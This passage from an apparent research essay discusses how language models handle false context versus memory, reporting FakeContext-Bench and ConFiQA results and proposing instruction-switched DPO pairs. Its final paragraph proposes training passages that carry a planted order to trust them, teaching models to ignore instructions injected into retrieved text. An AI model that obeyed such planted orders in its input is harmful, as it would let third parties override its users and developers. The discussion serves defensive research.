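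Obeying an instruction to ignore a passage is easier than answering truthfully, however, because the model never has to judge the passage.

### When the user doesn't state the rule

People don't always say how they want a model to treat their text. *In-Context Learning with Jurisdiction in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer it. Its benchmark, FakeContext-Bench, has 3,500 questions based on 700 false theories in seven subjects. Each prompt presents a theory, gives worked examples that follow it, and ends with a question about the real world.

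In one example, the user's theory is that force equals mass times final velocity divided by time. The question asks for the actual average force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The theory gives 24 newtons, and physics gives 8. The main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of responses that give the real-world answer, counting only responses that match one of these two answers.

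GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.1%, Kimi K3 44.8%, Qwen3.8-Max 42.4%, GLM-5.3 40.7%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 37.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%. These results don't prove that the models believed the theories, since a user who shows three answers worked out by one rule may well want the fourth worked out the same way. The examples had more influence than the theory. Removing the examples raised the Reality Rate of Qwen3 base models by about 30 points on average, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5.

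Li, Liu and colleagues also tested two existing ways of training models to learn from examples in a prompt. MetaICL trains on many tasks presented through examples, and Symbol Tuning replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols so that the model can't rely on what it already knows. MetaICL lowered the Reality Rate of all four models, with the largest drop in Llama 3.1 8B, from 20.5% to 4.3%. Symbol Tuning lowered it from 24.1% to 8.3% for Qwen3-14B but barely changed it for Llama. Neither method uses retrieved passages, but both resemble a one-sided pair set because following the input is always correct. These results are unusually direct evidence that such training can make a model follow false input more often.

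Their own method, J-ICL, mixes prompts in which the rule shown in the examples is valid with prompts that describe the rule as private, hypothetical or not in force. Supervised training always targets the answer under the valid rule. The Reality Rate rose to 43.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.9% for Qwen3-14B but did not improve for Qwen3-4B. All four models also learned better from valid examples. When training left out the prompts whose rules didn't apply, Qwen3-8B's rate was 17.3% instead of 34.0%.

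When a prompt stated explicitly that a rule applied, calling the rule official instead of private changed only about 3% of the answers, so the model wasn't just reacting to words like "private". But J-ICL covers only the truthful half of the switch, since it never trains a model to follow a false rule because the user wants it to.

### Model size and resistance to false input

Results on FakeContext-Bench and ConFiQA seem to conflict on how model size affects resistance to false context. Bi and colleagues found that larger models followed false passages less. On single facts, Llama2-13B followed them 55.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Llama2-7B. But Li, Liu and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models resisted false theories less.

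The second trend is weak because the decline comes from a single model. The Reality Rate was between 27.5% and 27.7% for the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 24.1% for the one with 14 billion.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments help explain the first. On all their questions, larger GPT-3.5-era models gave the remembered answer more often, but on only the questions that each model could answer from memory, larger models gave it less often. The smallest model could answer 121 of the questions from memory and the largest 2,773, so passages contradict a larger model's memory more often. ConFiQA doesn't check what each model remembers, which may partly explain its trend.

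The tasks also require different abilities. Any model can copy a name from a passage, but applying a false theory means working out a rule from examples, which larger models do better. The Qwen3 models in the size comparison were also base models, while ConFiQA's were chat models, which Pandere and colleagues found more resistant to short false statements. Size seems to improve both a model's memory and its ability to use its input, but not its ability to recognize which of them the user wants it to rely on.

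### One edited passage, two pairs

Nobody seems to have published preference training that teaches a model to switch between passage and memory on instruction, though the pairs would be easy to build. ConFiQA's edited passage about Bobby Moore, which makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić the US president, could appear in two pairs, one for each instruction.

| | Strict pair | Truthful pair |
|---|---|---|
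| Instruction | Answer only from the passage, even if it seems wrong | Give the true answer; the passage may be wrong |
| Passage and question | Same | Same |
| Preferred answer | Željko Komšić | Charles III |
| Rejected answer | Charles III | Željko Komšić |

Copying can't satisfy both pairs. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the Komšić answer has gained than the Charles III answer since training began, as measured by $g(y)$. If the model ignores the instruction, $\Delta$ is the same in both pairs, and the average DPO loss is

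$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\big)+\log\big(1+e^{\beta\Delta}\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \log 2$$

The loss starts at $\log 2$, or 0.693, and a model that ignores the instruction can never get below that. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that always favours the passage by 20 nats has a loss of 1.127, while one that favours the answer each instruction calls for by the same gap has a loss of 0.127.

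Other researchers have reversed DPO preferences in this way for different purposes. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (2024) swaps the preferred and rejected answers depending on whether the system prompt, the developer's standing instruction, calls for safe or uncensored replies. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) does the same with answers written to earn different scores on a rubric. RHIO's control tokens are a looser precedent, since they mark an answer as good or bad and don't specify which source the model should use.

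Minder and colleagues' pair accuracy is the best evidence that the idea would work with passages, although it comes from supervised training. Their weaker results on unfamiliar tasks and formats suggest that the training data would need instructions in many wordings and questions of several types.

As with the swapped pairs in the previous section, the training set would need cases where the passage is right. In the case about *The Cardinal*, for example, "Otto Preminger" is the preferred answer under both instructions. Some passages should also contain a planted order to trust them, with the preferences left unchanged, so that only the developer or the user can choose the mode.
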